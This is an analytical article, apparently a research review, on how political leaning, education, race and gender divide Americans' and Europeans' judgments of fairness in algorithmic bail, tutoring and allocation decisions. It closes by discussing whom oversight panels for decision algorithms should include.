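- Parents asked for a tutor if they thought their child needed one and they could not afford to pay.
- Counsellors applied a simple rule with a cutoff for test scores and family income.
- The district held a lottery in which students with greater need had better odds.

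All of these methods, like the algorithm, used school performance and family finances. The parents were therefore mostly judging how a district should use this information, while respondents to the bail survey were judging which information a court should use. Each parent said whether the algorithm or the existing method was fairer, and the table shows the percentage who chose the algorithm.

| Alternative | All parents | Liberal | Moderate | Conservative | College degree | Some college | High school or less |
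|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent requests | just over half | 62 | 48 | 32 | 70 | 49 | 40 |
| Counsellor judgment | just over half | 58 | 57 | 52 | 64 | 55 | 48 |
| Simple rule | 61 | 62 | 57 | 66 | 67 | 55 | 59 |
| Lottery | 81 | 81 | 83 | 81 | 83 | 82 | 80 |

Liberals and conservatives differed by 30 percentage points in how often they chose the algorithm over parent requests, and so did the most and least educated parents. If about 30% of the parents were liberal and 30% conservative, each group had about 330 people per alternative, and the margin of error on the political gap would be about 7 points either way (somewhat more with the survey weights). The political gaps for the other three methods are within that margin. Conservatives chose the algorithm over the simple rule slightly more often than liberals did.

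The exact size of the gap over parent requests is a little doubtful, because the published percentages do not fit together. With 30% liberals, 40% moderates and 30% conservatives, the three political groups would average

0.3 × 62 + 0.4 × 48 + 0.3 × 32 = 47%

but the figure for all parents is above half. The other three rows have no such problem. Johnson and Zhang got a similar result when they compared Republicans with Democrats, so the direction of the gap seems secure even if one of the percentages is wrong.

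The researchers had also expected parents of different races to disagree, since earlier research documents that schools respond more readily to white parents, but they found few consistent patterns. If the racial mix was the same for each alternative, roughly 130 Black and 700 white parents judged each one, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points for the gap between them. The study was unlikely to miss a racial gap as large as the political one over parent requests, but it could easily have missed a gap of 5 or 10 points. The researchers also varied the racial make-up of the district in the description, which made no difference to parents' answers.

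### Why liberals favoured the algorithm here

Conservatives preferred the algorithm to a lottery just as often as liberals did, so a general suspicion of algorithms can't explain their answers. They differed from liberals in their high opinion of parents' requests, and the 30-point gap may therefore reflect views of parents more than views of algorithms. The timing could have widened the gap, since in the autumn of 2021 "parents' rights" was a prominent conservative cause in disputes over what schools teach about race, gender and sexuality.

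The bail and tutoring results also come from different questions. Respondents to the bail survey rated features on a scale and had no alternative to compare the program with. Suppose a liberal would give a program 4 out of 7 for fairness and the official it replaces 3, while a conservative would give the program 5 and the official 6. Conservatives would then rate the program as fairer than liberals would, but if both groups were asked to choose the fairer of the two, liberals would choose the program and conservatives the official. These results would not contradict each other.

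The programs also differ in what a high score leads to, since it can keep someone in jail under a bail program but brings help under the tutoring program. A liberal who blames poverty for both crime and bad grades has reason to object to the first program and welcome the second. A conservative who thinks people should answer for their own choices might accept the use of a criminal record, and might also want tutors to go to families who make the effort to ask. One conservative parent wrote that "the act of reaching out shows parental involvement", and argued that tutoring would be less likely to be wasted on such families. If this view is typical, the same beliefs about personal responsibility could produce both results. Nobody has yet tested this by asking the same people about both programs.

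In a separate series of experiments on allocating scarce resources, participants valued impartiality and thought AI more capable of it than humans, but still preferred human decision-makers. When the researchers drew attention to human bias, participants preferred AI instead. A survey that mentions favouritism by counsellors may therefore find more support for an algorithm than one that does not.

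### Personal and impersonal knowledge

After choosing which method was fairer, parents explained their choice in writing. Johnson and Zhang read 422 of the answers and coded each for two themes. One was *targeting*, or how precisely a method directs tutors to the students who need them most. The other was *impersonality*, or whether a method relies on data and fixed procedures instead of someone's personal knowledge of the student. For each theme, they recorded whether the parent mentioned it and considered it good or bad. They then had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, code the other 3,890 usable answers. On answers set aside for checking, the model's codes matched theirs 86% to 91% of the time.

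Nearly all parents who mentioned targeting thought more of it was better, which explains why the lottery did so badly in every group. To these parents, a lottery could waste a tutor on a student who did not need one, even though the lottery in the description gave needier students better odds. Philosophers and social scientists sometimes recommend lotteries as a fair way to share scarce goods, because everyone has a chance and nobody can use personal connections to influence the result.

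Parents disagreed about whether impersonal knowledge makes a method fairer. Among those who raised the subject, nearly everyone who had chosen the algorithm thought it did, while nearly everyone who had chosen parents or counsellors thought it made a method less fair. A liberal parent with some college education liked that "a person's feelings about a kid" would not affect who got help. Another liberal parent pointed out that the students who most need a tutor sometimes have no parent asking for one. A conservative parent with no more than a high school education objected that "the predictive model doesn't SEE what's going on", whereas counsellors know the students and sometimes what is happening in their homes.

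This split is neat partly because of how the question was framed. Johnson and Zhang asked parents to explain why the method they had just chosen was fairer, and someone defending a counsellor against a computer program is almost bound to mention personal knowledge. The answers show what reasons people give, but it is harder to know whether those reasons led to the choice. Comparing groups gives better evidence. Among parents who judged the algorithm against counsellors or parent requests, those who were conservative or less educated were significantly more likely to see impersonal knowledge as a bad thing. So were Black and Hispanic parents, even though race was not consistently related to which method parents thought fairer.

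The distinction between personal and impersonal knowledge fits the results by education better than the results by politics. Less educated parents were less likely than graduates to choose the algorithm over either personal method, by 30 points for parent requests and 16 for counsellors. Conservatives differed clearly from liberals only over parent requests, even though a counsellor's judgment is just as personal as a parent's. This may be because counsellors work for the school and parents do not. Johnson and Zhang similarly conclude that conservatives value decentralised personal expertise, which they connect with research on conservatives' lower trust in science and central authority. On this reading, people with different levels of education disagree about whether to rely on data or people, while conservatives and liberals disagree about whether to rely on families or institutions.

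The education result was the opposite of what Johnson and Zhang had predicted. Studies of schools show that middle-class parents are better at getting teachers and counsellors to help their children, so one might expect educated parents to like a system of requests and other parents to distrust it. Perhaps less educated parents don't see this disadvantage, or see it but would still rather make their case to a person. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

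### After parents read about the algorithm's bias

The parents then read that, a year after adopting the model, the district had noticed a problem. The model had no grades or test scores from students' previous districts, so it wrongly rated students whose families moved often as having little need. Many of these students came from lower-income families, and none of them ever got a recommendation for a tutor. The researchers asked which method the district should use "with that update in mind".

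Before the update, 63% of parents had thought the algorithm was the fairer method. Afterwards, 43% recommended using it. Among those who had originally thought it fairer, 37% now recommended against it. Johnson and Zhang compared how often different groups turned against the algorithm in this way:

| Groups compared | Difference (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less minus college degree | 9.9 | 5.8 to 14.0 |
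| Income under $30,000 minus over $100,000 | 7.7 | 2.6 to 12.8 |
| Conservative minus liberal | −3.0 | −8.1 to 2.1 |
| Black minus white | 3.6 | −2.3 to 9.5 |
| Hispanic minus white | 4.7 | −0.4 to 9.8 |
| Asian minus white | −8.9 | −16.7 to −1.1 |

Poorer and less educated parents were the most likely to change their minds. Johnson and Zhang had considered two opposite predictions about education. Graduates might react more strongly because educated people tend to express more concern about unequal treatment, or less educated parents might react more strongly because the bias in this case hurt families more like theirs. The second consideration seems to have mattered more. Johnson and Zhang had also expected liberals to react more than conservatives, because liberals are usually more sensitive to inequality between groups. The estimated difference is in that direction, but it is small and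 its interval includes zero.

The education result may have another explanation. Only 57% of parents with a high school education or less initially chose the algorithm, compared with 71% of graduates. Those who did choose it may have been less committed to it and easier to dissuade. However, conservatives also started out less favourable than liberals (about 57% against 66%) and were no more likely to turn against the algorithm, so weak initial support can't fully explain the result.

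Some of the 37% may have been reacting to the change of question, since the second one asked which method the district should use, not which was fairer. Some parents also switched to the algorithm, probably for this reason. If 37% of the original 63% left, about 40% of all parents stayed with the algorithm. The other 3 percentage points of its final support must have come from parents who had first thought the old method fairer, or roughly one in eleven of them. Reading about a serious flaw in the algorithm is unlikely to have won them over. More likely, they thought the district should use it for other reasons, such as saving time. A comparison group that answered the second question without the update would have shown how much of the fall in support was due to the bias. Parents also read nothing about the biases of counsellors, rules or parent requests, and this omission could have made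 the algorithm look worse than its alternatives.

People who depend on a public service seem warier than others of automating it. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) reports a survey in which Americans chose whether a public servant or an AI program should decide welfare claims. The AI was one to six weeks faster than the usual eight-week wait, but wrongly rejected 5% to 30% more claims. Of the 506 people who answered from their own point of view, about 106 (21%) said they were welfare claimants. On average, claimants were less willing than others to let the AI decide, in all 36 combinations of speed and error. The analysis was exploratory and the sample of claimants was small, but the result agrees with the tutoring result. In both cases, the people most exposed to harm were the most opposed, so a panel with few of them would probably underestimate the opposition.

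### Education, race and gender beside politics

Johnson and Zhang tested each characteristic in a separate regression, so the political and educational gaps over parent requests are not adjusted for each other. American college graduates are more liberal than other Americans, so some of each gap must reflect the other, but neither can fully explain the other. Both gaps are 30 points, so education could explain the whole political gap only if every liberal parent had a college degree and no conservative parent had studied beyond high school. If, more realistically, 50% of liberal parents and 35% of conservative parents had a degree, and the 15-point difference consisted entirely of parents with a high school education or less, education would account for 0.15 × 30, or about 4.5 points, of the political gap.

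Politics therefore predicted what parents thought of requests about as well as education did, and much better than race. On counsellors, education was the better predictor, with a gap of 16 points against 6 for politics. Once parents had read about the bias, education predicted who changed their minds, but politics did not. The difference between those last two effects is 6.9 points, which is only just significant, with an interval from about 0.4 to 13.4 if the two estimates are independent. The gap between Asian and white parents at that stage was also larger than the political gap, though not significantly.

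The researchers recorded how many of the parents were men and women but did not report whether their answers differed by gender, so the survey cannot show whether politics or gender divides parents more. Johnson's *Prioritization within K-12 School Districts* describes a 2022 fellowship project that could fill this gap. Johnson planned to examine how experiences of school that differ by race and gender shape parents' views of fairness. Mothers and fathers may well deal with schools differently, and a system based on parents' requests would depend on which parent usually makes them.

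### Choosing between people for housing, tuition or COVID care

In another American experiment, 747 online workers chose directly between pairs of invented people who needed help with housing, college tuition or medical care for COVID-19. This was a *conjoint experiment*, in which researchers vary many details of each person at random and work out afterwards which details affected the choices. For any one detail, the effect is

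effect = (share chosen among people with the detail) − (share chosen among people without it)

If respondents choose 56% of the invented people who had a poor upbringing and 44% of those who did not, a poor upbringing raises a person's chance of getting help by 12 percentage points. The other details vary at random, so they balance out on average. Conjoint choices are hypothetical, but in an earlier comparison they came within two percentage points of people's real decisions.

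The experiment also varied how urgent the need was, whether the question was framed as reward or punishment, and whether it mentioned fairness. What people were competing for affected whom respondents chose, sometimes in ways the researchers could not have predicted.

Respondents favoured members of their own party. If asked directly, most would probably say that a hospital should not consider how its patients vote. In a conjoint experiment, however, party is one detail among many, and respondents can favour their own side without having to defend the principle. They may have used party to guess at things the description left out, such as whether a patient had taken precautions against COVID, so the result does not necessarily show hostility to the other party.

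An average over all respondents could hide this favouritism completely. If Democrats are 10 points more likely to help a fellow Democrat, and Republicans are 10 points more likely to help a fellow Republican, the two effects cancel out in a sample with equal numbers of each. In a sample that is 60% Democratic and 40% Republican, Democrats in need would come out ahead by

(0.6 − 0.4) × 10 = 2 percentage points

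If someone uses such choices to train an algorithm or to set the weight of each feature, the algorithm could favor whichever party had more members among the respondents. Removing party from the data would help, but features correlated with party, such as where someone lives, could still give that party part of the advantage.

Democrats also gave more weight than Republicans to a poor upbringing. This fits the main explanation that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues offer for the bail result, which is that liberals more often attribute people's difficulties to their circumstances. The evidence is indirect, because respondents could favour someone from a poor background out of sympathy or because they think the help would do more good, whatever they believe caused the person's problems.

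The two parties largely agreed about criminal history, whereas in the bail survey conservatives thought it fairer than liberals did to use a defendant's prior offences. Some of the difference in the bail survey may reflect a dislike of the whole bail program. A general dislike of the system can't affect a choice between two people who need housing, because one of them gets it regardless. The agreement supports this explanation, but only weakly, because the respondents were different and people may view a criminal record differently when allocating housing than when deciding whom to keep in jail.

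The experiment compared respondents only by party. Democrats and Republicans differed over upbringing and over each other, but men and women, or Black and white respondents, might have differed just as much. The experiment therefore can't show how politics compares with gender or race as a source of disagreement.

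## What national surveys show about fairness in AI

Questions about AI in bail and tutoring also raise disputes about crime or parents' rights. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked Americans about fairness across several kinds of AI system and recorded each respondent's politics, race and gender. Political leaning mattered most when respondents had to choose between fairness and accuracy, and much less when they only had to say how important fairness is.

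### Twelve values and four systems

Three groups took the survey: 743 people whose makeup as a group matched the US census in gender, age, race, region and income, 755 crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks, such as labelling data for AI), and 175 AI practitioners. After the researchers removed anyone who failed more than one attention check, 516 people remained in the census-matched group, along with 607 crowdworkers and 140 practitioners.

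Respondents began by picking the five most important values for AI from a list of twelve, taken mostly from published ethics guidelines. The survey defined each value. A fair system, for example, "treats all people equally" and works equally well whatever a person's race, gender, sexual orientation or ability. Respondents then read about four systems, which predicted whether a loan applicant would repay, whether a patient had a disease, which advertisements someone would respond to and which films they would enjoy. They rated how important seven of the values were for these systems. Finally, they chose between conflicting values. In one case, treating everyone equally might make the system's predictions less accurate, and respondents said whether the developers should put fairness or performance first.

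In the national sample, 76% of respondents picked safety as one of their five values, and more than 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. Respondents split almost evenly on whether to prioritize fairness or performance, a conflict that divided them more than any other in the survey.

### How the researchers coded political leaning

The paper reports a coefficient for political leaning but does not define one unit of political leaning. In the bail survey, one unit was a single step on a five-point scale. If one unit here is the full range from conservative to liberal, comparing the two coefficients directly would be wrong by a factor of four.

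We can work out the unit from the published results. The standard deviation of a characteristic is roughly

SD = (unexplained standard deviation of the answers) / (standard error × √*n*)

Political leaning in the paper is almost certainly coded from 0 at the conservative end to 1 at the liberal end, so its coefficient is the gap between the two extremes. The paper gives significance stars instead of standard errors, but the stars are enough to estimate how widely the variable is spread. The political coefficient for fairness against performance is 0.226 in size and has a p-value between 0.001 and 0.01, so its standard error is between about 0.069 and 0.088. With an unexplained standard deviation of 0.701 and 1,246 respondents, political leaning must have a standard deviation between 0.23 and 0.29, or slightly more if it is correlated with the other characteristics. Answers on a five-point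 scale typically have a standard deviation of about 1.2 steps, which is 0.3 when the scale is converted to run from 0 to 1, close to the estimated range.

By similar reasoning, importance ratings and experience of discrimination seem to run from 0 to 1, and preferences between two values from −1 to 1. The table shows the gaps on these scales, with positive numbers meaning more weight on fairness. The intervals are estimates based on the published significance levels and the make-up of the sample.

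| Groups compared | Importance of fairness (0 to 1) | Fairness over performance (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Most liberal minus most conservative | 0.06 (0.00 to 0.11) | 0.23 (0.07 to 0.38) |
| Black minus white | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.12) | 0.11 (−0.01 to 0.23) |
| Women minus men | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.08) | −0.06 (−0.14 to 0.02) |
| Most minus least experience of discrimination | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.06) | −0.02 (−0.17 to 0.12) |

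### Importance and priority

Black respondents rated fairness as more important than white respondents did, and women rated it as more important than men did. Political leaning had a modest effect on these ratings. Respondents at opposite ends of the political scale differed no more than Black and white respondents did, and those half the scale apart differed by only about 0.03.

Political leaning had a statistically significant effect on whether respondents chose fairness or performance, while race and gender did not. This doesn't show that political leaning is a better predictor than race, because the gap between Black and white respondents only narrowly missed significance and, at 0.11, was about the same as the gap between people half the political scale apart. The survey is good evidence that liberals put fairness first more often than conservatives do, but it doesn't settle whether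 Black and white Americans differ by just as much.

The two questions may give different results because respondents can rate one value as important without choosing it over another. Many rated both fairness and performance as extremely important. Women gave higher ratings than men to all seven values, including performance, and Black respondents gave higher ratings than white respondents to performance, safety and privacy as well as fairness. Women and Black respondents may take the risks of AI more seriously in general, or may be more willing to give high ratings. Either would raise their ratings of fairness without making them prefer it to something else.

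In the studies by Pierson and by Mourali and colleagues, which asked about harm to a particular group, women were more willing than men to give up accuracy. The question here didn't mention harm to any particular group, and women leaned slightly towards performance, if anything. This supports the idea that gender differences appear mainly when a question specifies who would be harmed.

Experience of discrimination did not predict putting fairness before performance, which surprised the researchers. People who reported more discrimination were more willing to put fairness before privacy and rated performance as less important, so it is hard to see why they were not also more willing to put fairness before performance. The interval is wide enough to include a moderate effect in either direction, but there is no sign that experience of discrimination explains the political difference or could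 serve as a proxy for it.

The type of system mattered more than any of these characteristics. Preferences shifted towards performance by 0.38 between the bank and the medical clinic, compared with 0.23 between the two ends of the political scale. This is presumably because most people care more that a diagnosis is accurate than that it is equally reliable for everyone.

### The politics of AI practitioners

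Among the practitioners, 52% described themselves as liberal-leaning, compared with 26% of the national sample. Practitioners chose fairness as one of their five values more often than the public did, and were more likely to put it before performance. Jakesch and colleagues calculate that political leaning explains about 27% of the difference between practitioners' and the public's views of fairness.

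Liberals were 10% more likely than conservatives to pick fairness. If that means 10 percentage points, and the practitioners' extra liberals took the place of conservatives, politics would raise the share of practitioners who picked fairness by roughly 0.26 × 10 = 2.6 points. If those 2.6 points are 27% of the difference, the full difference is about 10 points, and more than 7 of them must come from something else, such as training or the kind of person who goes into AI.

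But the practitioners rated fairness as less important than the national sample did, by 0.057 with politics and the other characteristics held constant, and they gave lower ratings to most other values too. Only 40% of them were women and 2.2% were Black, compared with 52% and 15% of the national sample, and the researchers attribute about 15% of the lower ratings to these differences. The practitioners' politics made them more favourable to fairness than the public, but their gender and racial make-up made them less so, so a team of developers can't be assumed to represent the public either politically or demographically.

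These percentages may not hold for the whole profession. Most of the practitioners answered an open call on Twitter, and the rest came from mailing lists at one large technology company. People who volunteer for a survey about responsible AI may well be more liberal, or more interested in fairness, than their colleagues.

### Polls on bias in 2025 and 2026

In 2018 Pew Research Center asked Americans about programs that score people for parole or screen job applicants. Newer polls still find little confidence in AI for such decisions. In a spring YouGov poll (2026), 32% of adults trusted AI to make unbiased decisions and 56% did not. Half thought it worse than professionals at choosing job candidates, and 57% thought it worse at judging court cases. In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), only 10% thought AI would make better parole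 decisions than people, and 55% were very or extremely concerned about bias in AI. Men and women in the general public differed little in their concerns.

Two polls asked about policies against bias and published their results by party, race and gender. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults for *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and respondents read arguments for and against each proposal before answering. The Leadership Conference, a civil rights organisation, surveyed 1,000 adults in May 2026, with extra respondents from several minority groups. The table shows the gaps between groups in percentage points.

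| Poll and question | Total in favour | Democrats minus Republicans | Black minus white | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation: test programs before use | 79% | −3 | −6 | −7 |
| Program for Public Consultation: audit programs already in use | 78% | −4 | −7 | −7 |
| The Leadership Conference: test for racial and gender bias before use | 66% | 12 | 2 | −3 |
| The Leadership Conference: make companies prove their systems do not discriminate | 75% | 9 | 6 | 2 |
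| The Leadership Conference: prevent discriminatory uses | 73% | 16 | 3 | 0 |

In the Maryland poll, Republicans were slightly more in favour of testing than Democrats, but the difference is within the margin of error, which is about 5 points if each party made up around two-fifths of the sample. Of the gaps by party, race and gender, only the gender gap is clearly larger than chance. Men supported testing more than women did, contrary to the usual expectation. The gap by education was larger than all three, with 93% of people with a postgraduate degree in favour of testing, compared with 75% of those with a high school education or less.

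In the poll by The Leadership Conference, the gap between parties was larger than the gaps by race and gender on every question, and it was larger still when only strong support was counted. Democrats were 16 to 20 points more likely than Republicans to be strongly in favour, Black respondents were 6 to 12 points more likely than white respondents, and women were 6 or 7 points more likely than men.

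Differences in wording may explain why The Leadership Conference's poll found a party gap and the Maryland poll did not. The Maryland proposals covered legal compliance, data privacy and security as well as bias, so a Republican could support them without thinking much about race. The Leadership Conference's questions were all about discrimination. However, the Maryland respondents also read an argument that AI treats racial minorities, older people and women worse than others. 77% of Republicans and 79% of Democrats found it convincing, which suggests that mentioning race is not enough to divide the parties.

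The comparison between the two polls may not tell us much, because the Maryland respondents were easily convinced. 69% of them, and the same share of Democrats, also accepted the opposing argument that federal officials could use the tests to insert their own bias. Agreeing with an argument is also a weaker commitment than supporting a policy. The polls took place nine months apart and used different samples. One came from an organisation that campaigns on the issue, and its poll mentioned none of the costs. Asking the same people about both a general test and a test for racial bias would give a clearer answer than comparing these two polls.

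Most Republicans and Democrats want someone to check AI systems for bias. Even in the poll with the larger party gap, 72% of Republicans wanted companies to prove that their systems do not discriminate, although a Republican president has attacked Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. People who support such checks can still disagree deeply about what counts as bias. A conservative who thinks an affirmative algorithm discriminates and a liberal who thinks it corrects discrimination could both favour the same test, then disagree about whether the algorithm had passed.

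Some of the polling on race does not include party. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views on use of AI in hiring* reports differences by education, race and ethnicity in answers to a December 2022 question about whether AI would treat job applicants more consistently than humans do. Among people who saw racial bias in hiring as a problem, 47% of Black adults thought AI could help, compared with 64% of Asian adults, according to Capital B, a news outlet. That 17-point gap is as large as any party gap in the table, and it is between two groups that the bail survey combined as "not white".

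### A party gap that changed direction

General attitudes to AI are an unreliable guide to the politics of fairness, because the parties' relative positions have reversed. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. By 2025 the parties were level, at 50% and 51%, according to Tech Brew's report on Pew's surveys, *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). In February 2026, a YouGov poll (2026) found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) also found that Republicans had the most trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, though the share with at least some trust had fallen from 41% to 35% in a year.

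When the bail survey took place in December 2021, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats, yet conservatives gave the bail program's features higher fairness ratings than liberals did. A general liking for AI is therefore unlikely to explain their ratings. If general attitudes do have some influence, the gap over bail could be wider today, because Republicans are now the more trusting party. The same change might narrow the gap over tutoring, where liberals were more favourable to the algorithm in November 2021.

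### Left and right in ten European countries

There is much less evidence from outside the United States. *Humans vs. AI* (Araujo, Brosius and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest relevant survey, using answers from 6,643 people in ten European countries, including Germany, France, Poland, Spain and Sweden. In July 2019, respondents read an explanation of automated decision-making by AI and rated how fair they thought such decision-making was, from 1 to 7. They had also placed themselves on an 11-point political scale, coded from −5 (left) to 5 (right).

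The average fairness rating was 3.75, slightly below the midpoint, and respondents on the left and right did not differ. The coefficient was 0.0001 per step, so the predicted gap between the two ends of the left-right scale is 0.001 points (interval about −0.14 to 0.14). The corresponding gap in the American bail survey was nearly one point. Men and women in Europe did not differ either (interval −0.06 to 0.07).

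Distance from the political centre did matter. The researchers measured it by squaring each person's position, which gives the same value to the far left and the far right. The coefficient was −0.006, so the model predicts that someone at either end will rate AI decisions

0.006 × 5² = 0.15 points

less fair than someone in the centre. This is a small effect, but the model also held trust in institutions such as parliament constant. People far from the centre often have less of that trust, and each extra point of it, on a seven-point scale, went with fairness ratings 0.15 points higher. The full difference between the centre and the extremes is therefore probably larger.

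The European result is compatible with the bail survey, because the Europeans were judging AI decisions in general, not the use of someone's juvenile record. Left and right did differ on the more specific question of whether a human professional or an AI would write news articles more accurately. On a seven-point scale, people at the right-wing end of the political spectrum leaned towards the AI by about half a point more than people at the left-wing end. The two groups showed no such difference on removing false posts from social media. Araujo and colleagues suggest that news is more politically divisive than moderation, and that people on the right may see AI as a way around mainstream journalists. Similarly, in the American parents' answers about tutoring, politics mattered most when the alternative was one that conservatives valued.

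An average over ten countries could also hide national differences. The model let average favourability towards AI vary by country, but used a single left-right effect for all ten. If the right found AI fairer in Poland and the left found it fairer in Spain, the two effects could cancel out. The survey did not report results by race, so it can't be used to compare politics with race in Europe.

American researchers could check their existing data for the European pattern. A model that fits a straight line from liberal to conservative, as the bail survey's did, can't detect a difference between the centre and both extremes. The bail survey probably had too few very conservative respondents for this check.

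## Who should be consulted about decision algorithms

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded from the bail survey that anyone who assembles a board or panel to oversee decision algorithms, at least in the United States, should consider its members' political leaning as well as their race and gender. This conclusion depends on several premises, and the survey supports only some of them.

### From disagreement to representation

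The people on such a panel have to make value judgments. They can use statistics to measure how well juvenile records predict new arrests, but not to decide whether a court should be allowed to hold what someone did at fifteen against them at thirty.

The argument also requires those judgments to differ by political leaning, which they do on some questions but not others. American liberals and conservatives, for example, disagreed clearly over the features used in bail decisions but not over a lottery for tutors, and the left and right in Europe did not differ over AI decisions in general. The argument therefore applies only to some decisions in some places.

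A panel can also be balanced by race and gender and still be politically one-sided. Given the 12-point gap between American men and women in support for the Republicans, replacing half of an all-male panel with women would lower the expected share of Republicans by only 6 points. Where the members come from probably matters more. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues note that existing oversight bodies include researchers, industry professionals, lawyers, journalists and human rights activists. They also cite research suggesting that media outlets, corporate boards and universities are becoming more politically uniform. The AI practitioners who answered the survey by Jakesch and colleagues lean liberal.

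In a small panel, chance can do the rest. Suppose an organiser draws 12 people at random from volunteers of whom a quarter are conservative, as in the bail survey. The panel will have three conservatives on average, but the chance that it has one or none is

0.75¹² + 12 × 0.25 × 0.75¹¹ = 0.16

or about one in six.

The remaining premise, that a panel should reflect the public's disagreements, is a moral claim, so no survey can establish it. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, the political theorist Mansbridge (1999) separates two jobs of a representative body. One is deliberation, or working out which policies are good and where people's interests conflict. For this, the body needs someone to speak for every group that has something relevant to add. The other is aggregation, or settling a conflict by counting votes, and for this it needs each interest represented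 in proportion to its numbers in the population. A panel that lists concerns about a bail program is deliberating. If it then votes on which features to allow, it is aggregating, and the number of liberals and conservatives matters much more.

Mansbridge also answers the objection that the list of groups to represent could go on forever. In 1981 two critics of a law requiring health advisory boards to be "broadly representative" of the local population wrote that "common sense rebels against representing left-handers or redheads". Mansbridge replies that left-handers should have a say when their perspective is relevant, for example in the design of surgical instruments, or when their interests conflict with other people's. By this test, political leaning should count when a panel decides whether juvenile records are fair enough to use. It matters less when the panel only ranks features, since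 liberals and conservatives rank them in nearly the same order. For a tutoring program, there would be reason to balance the panel by education as well.

Although one conservative is enough for deliberation in theory, Mansbridge thinks a disadvantaged group usually needs more than one representative in practice. Its members develop ideas together, they may not want to express an unpopular view alone, and others may not believe that a lone member speaks for many. They may also need to sit on several committees, and no single person can express the range of views within a group. Most of this seems true of any minority on a panel. The point about the range of views fits American conservatives particularly well, since some want strict punishment and others want the government to leave people alone.

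### Where the cut-off falls

A county might allow a feature only if its fairness rating is at least 4, the midpoint of the bail survey's scale. The table shows the survey model's predicted ratings for juvenile records. The reference person is the same as in the earlier table of predicted ratings, so is not white and has not attended a bail hearing. Each lower row differs from the reference row only in what its label names.

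| Feature and respondent | Very liberal | Liberal | Moderate | Conservative | Very conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juvenile misdemeanours, reference person | 3.39 | 3.79 | 4.20 | 4.60 | 5.01 |
| Juvenile felonies, reference person | 4.15 | 4.50 | 4.86 | 5.21 | 5.56 |
| Juvenile felonies, white | 3.74 | 4.09 | 4.44 | 4.80 | 5.15 |
| Juvenile felonies, attended a bail hearing | 3.33 | 3.68 | 4.03 | 4.38 | 4.74 |
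| Juvenile felonies, white and attended a bail hearing | 2.91 | 3.27 | 3.62 | 3.97 | 4.33 |

Juvenile misdemeanours pass with moderates and everyone to their right, but fail with liberals. Juvenile felonies pass with the reference person at every political position, but the margin is only 0.15 points when that person is very liberal, so a small effect can change the result. They fail if the very liberal respondent is white. Having attended a bail hearing lowers the rating as much as moving 0.824 / 0.353 = 2.3 steps to the left, so among people who have attended one, juvenile felonies fail with liberals as well as the very liberal.

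Both effects are uncertain, so the lower rows show only what could happen. Even so, they make it hard to argue that politics is the only thing worth balancing. A panel with several members who had attended bail hearings might reject the use of juvenile felonies even if its political makeup matched the country's.

The same arithmetic works for whole panels. Imagine one panel of 12 with three very liberal members, six liberals, two moderates and one conservative, and another with four liberals, four moderates and four conservatives. Both could have the same number of women and the same racial mix. The members of the liberal panel are on average 1.08 steps from the very liberal end, and those of the even panel 2 steps. If they otherwise resemble the reference person, their average ratings for juvenile misdemeanours are

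3.386 + 0.405 × 1.08 = 3.82 and 3.386 + 0.405 × 2 = 4.20

so the county would ban the feature on the advice of one panel and allow it on the advice of the other. If three-quarters of the members of both panels were white, both averages would fall by about 0.17 points. The two panels would still disagree, though the even one would approve the feature by only 0.02 points.

The county's cut-off of 4 is also arbitrary, and a different number would change which features are disputed and who disagrees. With a cut-off of 3, the reference person would accept both kinds of juvenile record whatever their politics, but liberals would reject the use of age (2.81) and moderates would narrowly accept it (3.03). With a cut-off of 5, conservatives would accept juvenile felonies and moderates would reject them. Whoever sets the cut-off may therefore have as much influence as the people who give the ratings,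 so it would make sense to ask the panel about the cut-off too.

### What race and gender bring besides opinions

Some reasons for including people of different races and genders on a panel do not depend on how they answer surveys. One is that some groups are harmed more by a program's errors, as Black defendants were in Broward County. They have a reason to be heard even if, on average, they rate every feature the same as everyone else does.

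People may also have a claim to be consulted because of what they know from experience. Mansbridge thinks that this knowledge matters most when interests are *uncrystallised*, meaning that an issue is new, parties have not organised around it and candidates have not taken positions. She gives an example from 1993, when Carol Moseley-Braun was the only Black member of the US Senate. A colleague had added an amendment to an unrelated bill to renew a design patent that featured the Confederate flag. Moseley-Braun noticed it and persuaded enough senators to change their votes to defeat the amendment. She had probably never mentioned the subject in her campaign, so voters could not have chosen her for her position on it. Most questions about the features in a risk score are also uncrystallised, and someone with the right experience might notice a problem that a survey's designers had not thought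 to ask about.

Mansbridge also argues that where one group has long dominated another, people have more trust in someone who shares their background and speak more openly to them. She cites a study in which Black Americans were more likely to contact their representative in Congress if that person was Black. A similar study found no such difference for women, which suggests that the argument from trust is stronger for race than for gender. Her other two reasons are that having members of a historically excluded group in office helps to show the public that they are able to govern, and makes the institution more legitimate in the group's eyes.

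Mansbridge draws on Anne Phillips, another political theorist, who calls this kind of representation the "politics of presence". Phillips argues that parties bundle ideas into packages that leave some concerns out, and that people tend to press their own concerns more vigorously than others do for them. If so, a panel of white liberals and white conservatives could span the political scale and still miss something that matters to Black defendants.

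All of this is a good case for keeping race and gender in the selection, but it counts against adding political leaning only if there are too few seats for everything. Mansbridge proposes three questions for deciding which groups deserve special efforts to include them: whether the existing process gives the group fewer seats than its share of the population, whether its members think they can represent themselves, and whether dominant groups have ever deliberately kept them out. Black Americans and women were plainly kept out, since the law once denied both the vote. Conservatives may be scarce on technology panels, but they have no comparable history. Their claim is that they would decide some questions differently, so it is strong when a panel votes on those questions and fairly weak otherwise.

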